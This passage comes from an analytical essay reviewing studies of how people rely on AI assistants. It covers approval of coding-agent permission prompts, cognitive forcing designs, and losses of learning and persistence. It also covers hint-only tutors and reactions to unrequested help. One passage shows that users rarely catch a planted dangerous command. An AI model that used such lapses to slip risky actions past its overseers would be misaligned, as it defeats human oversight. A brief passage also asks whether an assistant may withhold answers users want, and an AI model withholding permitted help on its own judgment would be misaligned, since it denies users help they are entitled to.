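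The survey also didn't test anyone's ability before or after using AI. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI* (Al-Sibai, 2025) presented the survey under a headline saying that such people were losing critical thinking skills, which a single survey of this kind can't establish.

### Approving actions unread

When an assistant only gives advice, the user has to act on it and may notice a mistake while doing so. An agent that runs commands itself removes that opportunity. Designers often replace it with a permission prompt, which corresponds to the third rung of the ladder, where the assistant prepares an action and waits for the user to approve it.

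Users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding assistant, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

A test with a known right answer is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

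The setting may have made people look more careless than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone who would protect a company's database may click through warnings in a test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over a session could also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

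Anthropic also had an interest in finding that people are bad at deciding which commands to approve, because it published these figures to support a new default that replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Still, its usage data suggest that many customers find the prompts a burden. About 62 per cent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

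The more questions an assistant asks, the less attention users may pay to them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each approval prompt properly takes ten seconds. A user would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command she met, and she would still have to recognise it. If that command would delete the company's accounts, the three hours would be well spent. But day to day she notices only the lost time, because every prompt she has ever approved turned out to be fine. The dangerous prompt also looks much like the others, so she can't tell when to read more carefully.

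An extra prompt therefore takes up the user's time and can also make them less attentive to later prompts. If repetition caused the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, then asking 50 routine questions before asking about a dangerous action cuts the user's already small chance of stopping that action by about 70 per cent. The earlier calculation about the second bug gave every offer the same value. If attention wears out, a question's value depends on how many came before it, so an assistant should save its questions for the actions that matter most.

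Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and 3 per cent of single actions. Anthropic doesn't test why, but what users are asked to judge probably matters. A plan describes what the assistant is going to do, and users have opinions about that. The accountant can tell that "match refunds by date" is wrong for her ledger. She may not understand the command that carries it out even if she reads every character, so her approval of it would be a formality.

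Timing may contribute as well. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, when changing course is easy, while permission prompts interrupt a user who may have turned to something else. The two rejection rates also measure slightly different things. Someone may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of another requirement. The 39 per cent rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but not that they find the errors in them.

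### Making people think before they accept

If people accept advice because accepting is easy, a designer can make accepting harder by adding a cognitive forcing function. This is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement as someone makes a decision and prompts them to reason. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out another diagnosis before settling on one.

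Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs for AI advice with 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Depending on the design, the others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

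When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it to the wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time. With forcing, they did so 48 per cent of the time. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another. The percentages who picked the right ingredient to remove show how much this achieved:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
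| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate on questions where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on them. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent against 72, so some of the reduction in over-reliance probably came with more under-reliance. That trade is worthwhile if over-reliance would do more harm than under-reliance, as it would for a command that might wipe a database but probably wouldn't for a recipe.

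The forcing designs had other drawbacks for participants. A 30-second wait at each of the 13 questions in a block adds six and a half minutes, in a study that took 15 minutes on average. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for willingness to use the system often, though these two differences were small enough to be chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses designs by user ratings could therefore end up with the ones that people check least.

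Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, a personality trait defined as how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high and low in the trait improved by similar amounts on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove. On the full task, which included finding the best substitute, only those high in the trait improved significantly, from 2 to 11 per cent correct.

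Later work is less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on AI plans for writing tasks. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

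People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question. But none of the three forcing groups differed significantly from the control group in over-reliance. People still found the what-if question more helpful, which is another reason not to judge these designs by users' opinions.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, associated the question about assumptions with less accurate feedback than in the control group. That result is hard to interpret because the analysis also reverses the order of the other groups and makes the faulty plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, so it may have swapped right and wrong answers. Regardless, the experiment gives no firm evidence that either question is better than a "Proceed" button. It does show that people can accept a faulty plan, even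 if they generally scrutinize plans more than single commands.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a weaker form of commitment than Buçinca and colleagues did. Their participants had already read the AI's plan and draft before the forcing began, so they had no independent answer to compare with the AI's. Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results in their review of many kinds of intervention, counting seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect.

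Asking users to commit to an answer first also works only if they can come up with one. The accountant can't draft a script, but she could write down the totals she expects before the assistant's script runs. Waiting takes less effort, but a 30-second pause before each of 50 permission prompts would add 25 minutes to a session, and many users would presumably turn the prompts off. Forcing is easier to justify for a few consequential decisions, such as approving a plan or deleting records, than for every step an assistant takes.

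## How ready answers displace practice and persistence

People learn to produce answers, or to check an assistant's, mostly by doing the work themselves. Suppose the trainee programmer writes the reconciliation script himself, and its first run finds no matches. He prints a few entries, sees that the bank puts the day before the month while the ledger does the opposite, and corrects his code. The next time two lists fail to match, he will probably check the dates early. If an assistant had written the script, he would have had a working version sooner, but he would not have had to find out why a first attempt failed.

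The assistant may also change how much effort people think the next problem deserves. Twenty minutes spent tracing a fault can feel like a waste to someone used to getting an answer in ten seconds, though it feels normal to someone who has always worked that way. Several research teams have looked for these effects by testing people after giving them AI help and then taking it away.

### Solving problems after the AI has gone

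In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with problems like 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to ones that took up to three steps. For the first 12 problems, 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided.

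Participants could skip problems, but wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so they had no financial reason to skip instead of trying. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that participants had given up.

The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third replaced fractions with reading comprehension. The table gives average results, as percentages, on the three unaided problems at the end of each experiment.

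| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because they wanted only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying from GPT-5. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weaker participants probably remained in the AI group.

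By a rough calculation, if the excluded people had stayed in and solved a quarter of the final problems, the averages would have been about 56 per cent with AI and 61 per cent without, a gap of 5 points. If they had solved none, the gap would have disappeared.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluded people who solved none of them. Together with the attention check, this removed 41 people from each group. This time the control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared before the final problems. The remaining 6-point gap in solving was statistically significant, but the 3-point difference in skipping was not. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap in solving was similar, at 78 against 85 per cent.

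Liu and colleagues urged the control group to take their time in the second and third experiments, and to use pen and paper in the second, but gave the AI group no such advice. This flaw, which they don't discuss, could account for some of the gap between the groups in both solving and skipping.

### Less practice or less patience

The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, and one of the three final fraction problems was an exact repeat of one of them. Someone who had worked it out by hand within the previous half hour had an advantage over someone who had asked for the answer. The test measured the benefit of the practice that the AI users had missed, so their lower score than the control group's doesn't mean that they had lost any ability.

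The effect on persistence is harder to interpret, but Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI help might reduce it. If an assistant finishes a task in seconds, people may start to expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels like more effort than before. They then hand over more work, which lowers their expectations of how long tasks should take even further. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out that they could have solved it, so they have less reason to keep trying.

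The experiments didn't test either explanation. A simpler one is that people who have practised less find the next problem harder, so they are more likely to skip it. The reading experiment is some evidence against this, because the AI users skipped more even though five practice questions are unlikely to improve an adult's reading much. But that experiment counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, and only the control group had instructions to take their time. The evidence that AI help reduces persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces unaided performance.

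### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Their final results, again in percentages, differed considerably:

| Reported use | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61 | 65 | 13 |
| For hints or clarification | 27 | 76 | 5 |
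| Not at all | 12 | 89 | 7 |
| Control group, no AI | – | 77 | 7 |

The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that asking for hints protects people or that asking for answers harms them. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions, or more conscientious, to begin with. The four groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but three easy problems can't measure small differences in skill, and they are a poor guide to how someone will behave when the work gets harder.

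The people who ignored the assistant worked alone, much as the control group did, but solved 89 per cent of the final problems against the control group's 77. The assistant can't have caused that difference if they didn't use it. They were probably better at fractions or keener to do them, and the people who sought hints could have differed from those who sought answers in the same way. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, an experimenter would have to assign hints at random to find out whether they help.

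### Learning a programming library

The fraction experiments gave people little reason to learn. In the experiment with 52 developers mentioned earlier, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) chose a task closer to professional work, although they too paid participants a flat fee. All the developers used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once.

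The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half of them could also ask GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Afterwards, without AI, everyone took a quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

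The developers who had used AI scored about 50 per cent on average, and the others about 67 per cent. (Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

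Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see where the learning had come from. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Many of the extra errors concerned Trio itself. For example, a programmer who passes Trio the result of a function instead of the function itself gets an error message that makes sense only to someone who understands how Trio starts its tasks. The two groups differed most on the quiz questions about finding errors, which fits the idea that developers learned from the errors they ran into.

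Physical effort seems to have mattered less. Developers who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored no better. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant:

| How the developer used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
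| Had it check and fix code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, close to the score of the developers without AI. These three patterns therefore seem to have preserved learning, but with little sign of improving it, since the 86 per cent comes from only two people. Like the fraction solvers, the developers also chose their own way of working. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have been lost already, and their low scores would then partly reflect that difficulty.

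Still, the table suggests that who writes the code matters less than whether the developer then thinks about it. Two people let the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood what it had written. The trainee could do the same with his reconciliation script by asking why it converts the dates before comparing them. He would have to ask unprompted, though, because an assistant would normally stop after delivering a working script.

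### A tutor that gives hints

An assistant can also be designed to leave some of the work to the user. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared a tutor that would give answers with one that would give only hints. Their experiment involved nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

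In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

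| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, or about 5 points out of 100. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and did not change exam scores. Its hints therefore prevented the harm, but the students learned no more than their classmates did from a textbook. Some of the hints may have given too much help, since students who solved practice problems with GPT Tutor could not solve similar ones alone an hour later.

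GPT Tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, which GPT Base lacked. This second difference makes it harder to tell what prevented the harm. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, so its users could have done badly in the exam because they had copied a wrong method.

Bastani and colleagues compared problems to check whether GPT Base's mistakes explained the harm to learning. On problems where it often made mistakes, its users did much worse in practice but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Both findings suggest that students used the tutor as a substitute for their own work, and that doing so harmed them more than the tutor's errors did. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so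 a student today would be less likely to learn a false method but would have more reason to copy.

The students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. If the trainee relies on his own sense of progress to decide when to ask for hints, he may make the same mistake.

### Stepping in after a mistake

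A tutor that gives only hints still lets students ask for help before they have tried anything. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) made participants attempt each problem before getting help. They recruited 400 adults who could not set up a simple equation for the amount of fencing around a field, and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation. Another saw the equation with a general explanation, and a third saw that explanation plus an AI-written explanation of their own mistake. The fourth group talked with an AI tutor that asked leading questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

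In one problem, a dog owner has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which left out a whole side. The tutor first asked what the equation would be without a gate, then whether the gate took up the entire side or only part of it. The participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Conversations like this led to a correct answer after 131 of the group's 206 errors.

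In a test straight afterwards, this group scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practised problems than the two groups that had explanations. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, and the result only just reached statistical significance. The group did no better on two questions that went beyond the practised skills. Its participants also spent 13.3 minutes on the session because of the conversations, compared with about 7 in the other groups. The experiment can't show whether six more minutes of ordinary practice would have helped as much.

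The participants did not seem to mind the extra work. They found the session less frustrating and more interesting than the groups with explanations did. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, however, people found forced effort more complex than just seeing the AI's suggestion. One difference is that the tutor helped people finish what they had started, while a 30-second delay only made them wait.

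Neither kind of explanation was reliably better than just showing the correct equation. So when people have already tried a problem, a ready answer may be nearly as useful as a careful explanation. The same answer does more harm if people see it before trying the problem, because they have no attempt to compare it with.

### Tutors and study modes in use

Most tutors that withhold answers wait for the student to ask for help, and many students don't ask. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low describe a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students in remedial mathematics used the Khan Academy practice website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, set to coach them without giving answers. This raised their achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student to about the 53rd percentile.

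The students in the comparison group had other digital programs and small-group teaching, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site, so the effect doesn't isolate what the AI tutor added. Asher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.10 standard deviations for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without generative AI, which suggests the tutor added little.

Asher and colleagues report that the median student in the trial consulted Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for keen students who wanted to use it well, but "most students don't use it that way."

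Results look somewhat better when the tutor is built into the exercise. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested AI tutoring in mathematics practice that required students to get three answers right in a row. The requirement alone did not improve scores on a later test. Adding the AI tutor produced gains, mostly on the material students had practised, but these were only marginally significant.

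Companies have also added learning modes to their general assistants. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for two exams, some with ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students step by step, and others with ordinary web search and videos. The study mode group scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, though technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

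The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports a larger gain from Guided Learning, a similar mode in Google's Gemini. In an eight-week trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools, Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by 0.258 standard deviations. The strongest students gained most, so such a tutor may widen the gap between students even while it helps on average.

These trials show that AI tutoring can help, but not that withholding the answer is the reason. OpenAI had no group that studied with ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics may have come from having any AI at all. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a more direct test. The planned study would compare a tutor with strict safeguards against revealing solutions, a version that may explain the answer, and no tutor, using an exam without AI two weeks later.

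Even a tutor that teaches well has to compete with assistants that simply answer. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment, 35 per cent of the developers asked to work without AI used it anyway. Liu and colleagues expect study modes to help only "at the margins", because users will still be tempted to hand over the work. They want AI developers to optimise assistants for users' long-term ability as well as their immediate satisfaction. That raises the moral question of whether an assistant may withhold an answer from someone who wants it.

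### When unrestricted access helps

Unrestricted AI does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some could use any AI tool, and the rest could use none. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Students in that group had broken the rules more often on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

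With AI available, students spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching. That is a good exchange for someone who needs to learn how gene editing works, but not for the trainee, who needs to practise writing the script.

Contractor and Reyes also paid students partly according to their performance, so the students had a reason to learn that Liu and colleagues' participants lacked. How students used the AI seems to have mattered too. Those who used it mainly for explanations kept their gains in test scores and tended to write better essays without it a week later. Those who had it draft their essays wrote slightly better ones at the time, but that advantage disappeared. As in the earlier experiments, students chose how to use the AI.

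Fischer, Rau and Rilke did randomize access to an AI tutor. They gave 334 university students economics material to study for an exam with a cash incentive. Some could use the tutor from the start, while others had to read alone first. The students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait. This counts against a rule that people should always work alone before getting help. It does not contradict the experiment with the fencing problems, because reading a textbook is different from attempting a problem, and a student confused by an early passage may gain nothing by reading on without help.

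### Skills people can afford to lose

Even where AI reduces learning, the loss may not matter. Few adults need to multiply fractions by hand, and drivers can leave repairs to a mechanic, as Maes argued. The calculator studies are encouraging too.

Liu and colleagues reply that people need simple skills in order to learn more advanced ones. A child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do every sum. This is a strong reason to protect children's practice, but it applies much less to the adults in the researchers' own experiments, most of whom presumably no longer need to learn algebra.

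Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less as AI writes more code, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. They tested the skills a person needs to supervise an assistant, such as finding errors and understanding what code does, so the gap they found is in skills they had already judged worth keeping.

This answers the objection only as long as people need to check the code. If assistants become reliable enough that checking rarely finds errors, fewer people will need the skill. A company would still need someone to handle the exceptions Bainbridge described, but it may need only a few people, and the trainee would have to consider whether he wants to be one of them.

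Persistence is harder to dismiss than a single skill, because people need it for nearly everything. If getting quick answers to fractions makes someone less willing to struggle with a difficult contract or a child's illness, handing over even a useless skill does harm. The loss is very small if it only makes them less willing to do fractions. Liu and colleagues measured skipping on the same kind of problem the AI had just solved, so their results fit either possibility. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving people AI help with fractions and then timing how long they persist with an unrelated puzzle.

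### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments lasted less than an afternoon. Liu and colleagues' took about 15 minutes, and participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. Liu and colleagues warn that small effects could build up over years of daily use until they are hard to reverse. That is possible, but the size of the effect in one session is almost no guide to how it would build up. The same drop cannot simply repeat every session, because someone who began with a solve rate of 77 per cent and lost 6 percentage points each time would be unable to solve anything after 13 sessions.

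Some of the effect could fade quickly. People who lose a helpful tool partway through a task may skip a few problems out of annoyance and then settle down. Half an hour with a textbook might also be enough for the AI users to make up the practice they missed. None of these short experiments gave them that time to see how quickly they caught up.

Other effects could grow over time. A trainee who has an assistant write his first script will find the second one harder to write alone, so he has more reason to ask again, and by the tenth he may lack the basics that the later ones assume. A one-hour experiment with a single library can't detect this. Shen and Tamkin also used a chat assistant that users had to ask for each piece of code. They expect agents that do whole tasks to harm learning more, but didn't test any. All these experiments studied people learning or practising something, so they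 don't show whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have.

The longer studies have different weaknesses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and finds that generative AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students gained. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so the study infers its effect by comparing problems that AI can easily solve with others, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The result supports the short experiments, but it depends on no other change having affected those kinds of work differently.

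UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes a semester-long comparison of two sections of an economics course. The 29 students who had guidance on using AI were more engaged and confident than the 28 who could not use it, but they scored no differently on the exams. With so few students, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

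To measure the effects of years of use, researchers would need to follow the same people for a long time and test them at intervals without AI. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a study with the University of Tartu and Stanford that will track persistence and test results among nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. That is much shorter than a school career, but long enough for students to form habits and get over the annoyance of losing a chatbot.

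## Why help that nobody asked for is often rejected

Many participants in the learning experiments asked for more help than was good for them, but people often reject help that an assistant volunteers. They close the message, ignore it or turn the feature off, even if the help would have been useful. The reasons matter to designers because a change that removes one objection can leave another in place or make it worse.

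### Three causes of rejection

Suppose the accountant is writing a commentary on the year's results for her directors, and an assistant interrupts with an unrequested paragraph about exchange rates. The paragraph is accurate, but she might still reject it. The message may distract her while she is working out why costs rose in March. She may take it to imply that she can't write the commentary by herself. Or she may think of the commentary as her own work and not want anyone else's paragraph in it.

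These three causes (interruption, implied incompetence and takeover) often occur together, but they make different predictions about what would make the help more welcome:

| Change | If the problem is interruption | If it is implied incompetence | If it is takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until she finishes a section | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Ask before adding the paragraph | Little effect, because the question also interrupts | Little effect, because the offer has the same implication | Helps |
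| Give a hint instead of a paragraph | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Wait for her to request help | Helps | Helps | Helps only if she still decides what goes in |

People also reject help because it is wrong or useless, so a high rejection rate isn't evidence for any of these causes by itself.

### Help that seems to question someone's competence

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether unrequested help makes people doubt their own competence or doubt that others see them as competent. They call this self-threat, and earlier research had found it when colleagues help each other without being asked.

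In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help with ideas and that it had agreed. Others read that a message from ChatGPT popped up while they worked, beginning "Hey, let me help you with this." Two more groups read the same scenarios with a colleague called Taylor in place of ChatGPT. Everyone then rated statements about self-threat, such as "Makes me question my competence", and about their willingness to accept the help.

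The second experiment, with 571 workers, used a fictional PowerPoint assistant and split unrequested help into two kinds. In one scenario, the assistant offered to work on some ideas and asked, "Would you like me to proceed?" In the other, it said it had taken "the liberty of helping" and attached a draft presentation. The two scenarios correspond to the second and fourth rungs of the ladder of initiative. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

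| Scenario | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Experiment 1: colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| Experiment 1: ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Experiment 1: ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Experiment 2: AI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Experiment 2: AI, offered unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Experiment 2: AI, provided unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

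In both experiments, unrequested help raised participants' self-threat and made them less willing to accept the help. But every self-threat average was well below 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant didn't find even unrequested help threatening. Most were also still willing to accept it.

Unrequested help raised self-threat above the level for requested help by a full point when it came from the colleague, but by only a third of a point when it came from ChatGPT. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either, but requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague for help is part of a normal exchange of favours, which an AI system can't take part in. Another possibility is that people worry about how using AI will look, since one of the five statements used to measure self-threat was about losing status by using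 the helper's ideas.

Harari and Amir expected an offer of help to be less threatening than help given without asking. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.518), and offers were rated slightly more threatening on average. By a rough calculation from their figures, an offer might still be less threatening, but by no more than about 0.2 points. This is what we would expect if unrequested help is threatening because it implies incompetence, since the accountant can feel insulted by an offer before she has answered it. Horvitz's calculation would therefore need an extra penalty for unrequested offers as well as for unrequested actions.

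This result doesn't show that people accept an assistant acting without permission. One group immediately received a finished draft, while the other was asked to upload their data, so the draft's value may have made up for the assistant not asking first. An attached draft is also easy to ignore. People would probably have reacted differently if the assistant had rewritten their slides or sent them to the client.

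Self-threat also seems to explain only part of the fall in willingness. In the first experiment, each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness. Unrequested help from ChatGPT raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which would account for about 0.14 of the 0.52-point fall. For offers in the second experiment, the same calculation accounts for about 0.22 of the 0.50-point fall. These shares are uncertain because Harari and Amir measured self-threat but didn't vary it separately. Someone who dislikes AI might report more threat and less willingness without the threat causing the drop in willingness.

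Imagined scenarios are good for isolating a cause. Harari and Amir assigned them at random, and nobody could reject the help for turning out to be poor. Participants had no real presentation to finish, so a message couldn't make them lose their place. Interruption can therefore explain little of the result, except through what participants imagined. But because nobody was interrupted during real work, the experiments can't show how much implied incompetence matters there compared with interruption.

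They also cannot show what people would actually do. Someone who says they would resent a pop-up may accept it an hour before a deadline, and someone who feels threatened by the first message may not notice the twentieth. Harari and Amir chose a presentation partly because other people would judge it, and they caution that the effect may be weaker in private or routine work. The accountant, for example, might resent help with her commentary but welcome it with the monthly reconciliation.

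### Suggestions that come at the wrong moment

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. For five days, 15 professional developers did their normal work while an assistant in one of the company's code editors suggested code improvements without being asked. The study recorded how the developers responded to the suggestions, which they could open, dismiss or ignore.

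The study recorded 229 suggestions. Each appeared after a developer did one of three things: made a commit (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history), turned down an edit the AI had proposed, or gave the AI an unclear instruction.

| Moment | Suggestions | Opened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52 |
| After an unclear instruction | 35 | 46 |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31 |

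Developers dismissed 62 per cent of the suggestions that followed a declined edit, and one said the suggestions felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive at natural breaks in their work, when they have less to keep in mind. A developer who tried an early version of the tool said they preferred to write code first and improve it later.

The figures only partly support this. Developers opened almost as many suggestions after an unclear instruction, which also comes in the middle of a task, as after a commit. A declined edit differs in that the developer has just refused the AI's help, so the high dismissal rate that follows may reflect dissatisfaction with the AI more than bad timing. Separating the two would require an experiment that shows the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments.

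The sample is also small. Thirty-nine suggestions followed declined edits, so the 62 per cent represents about 24 dismissals. Kuo and colleagues had usage data from 18 machines on the first day but only eight by the fifth. They take the fairly steady rates over the week as a sign that the suggestions kept their value, but the developers who liked the suggestions least may have been the ones who stopped using them. Developers also did not necessarily use the suggestions they opened. In a survey at the end, only 27 per cent of the developers called the suggestions reliable, and 47 per cent felt comfortable accepting them.

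Kuo and colleagues also measured how long developers took to accept or copy code in the chat panel. Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds when the assistant had started the conversation and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. If this comparison were fair, unrequested help would be easier to understand than requested help, perhaps because it arrives when the developer is ready for it.

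However, most of the unrequested suggestions were patches, which developers could apply directly and see as changes in the editor. Example snippets, which developers had to adapt, made up 42 per cent of the requested suggestions and 15 per cent of the unrequested ones. Developers may also ask about harder problems than the ones an assistant picks out. The difference in time is therefore weak evidence that taking the initiative helped.

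A suggestion that comes too early breaks a person's concentration and may also make them feel slow. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that joined in while people were reasoning. One participant felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when it responded before they had finished forming a thought. Others wanted SpotMe to anticipate more than it did, so no single delay would have suited everyone.

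### Help that takes over someone's own work

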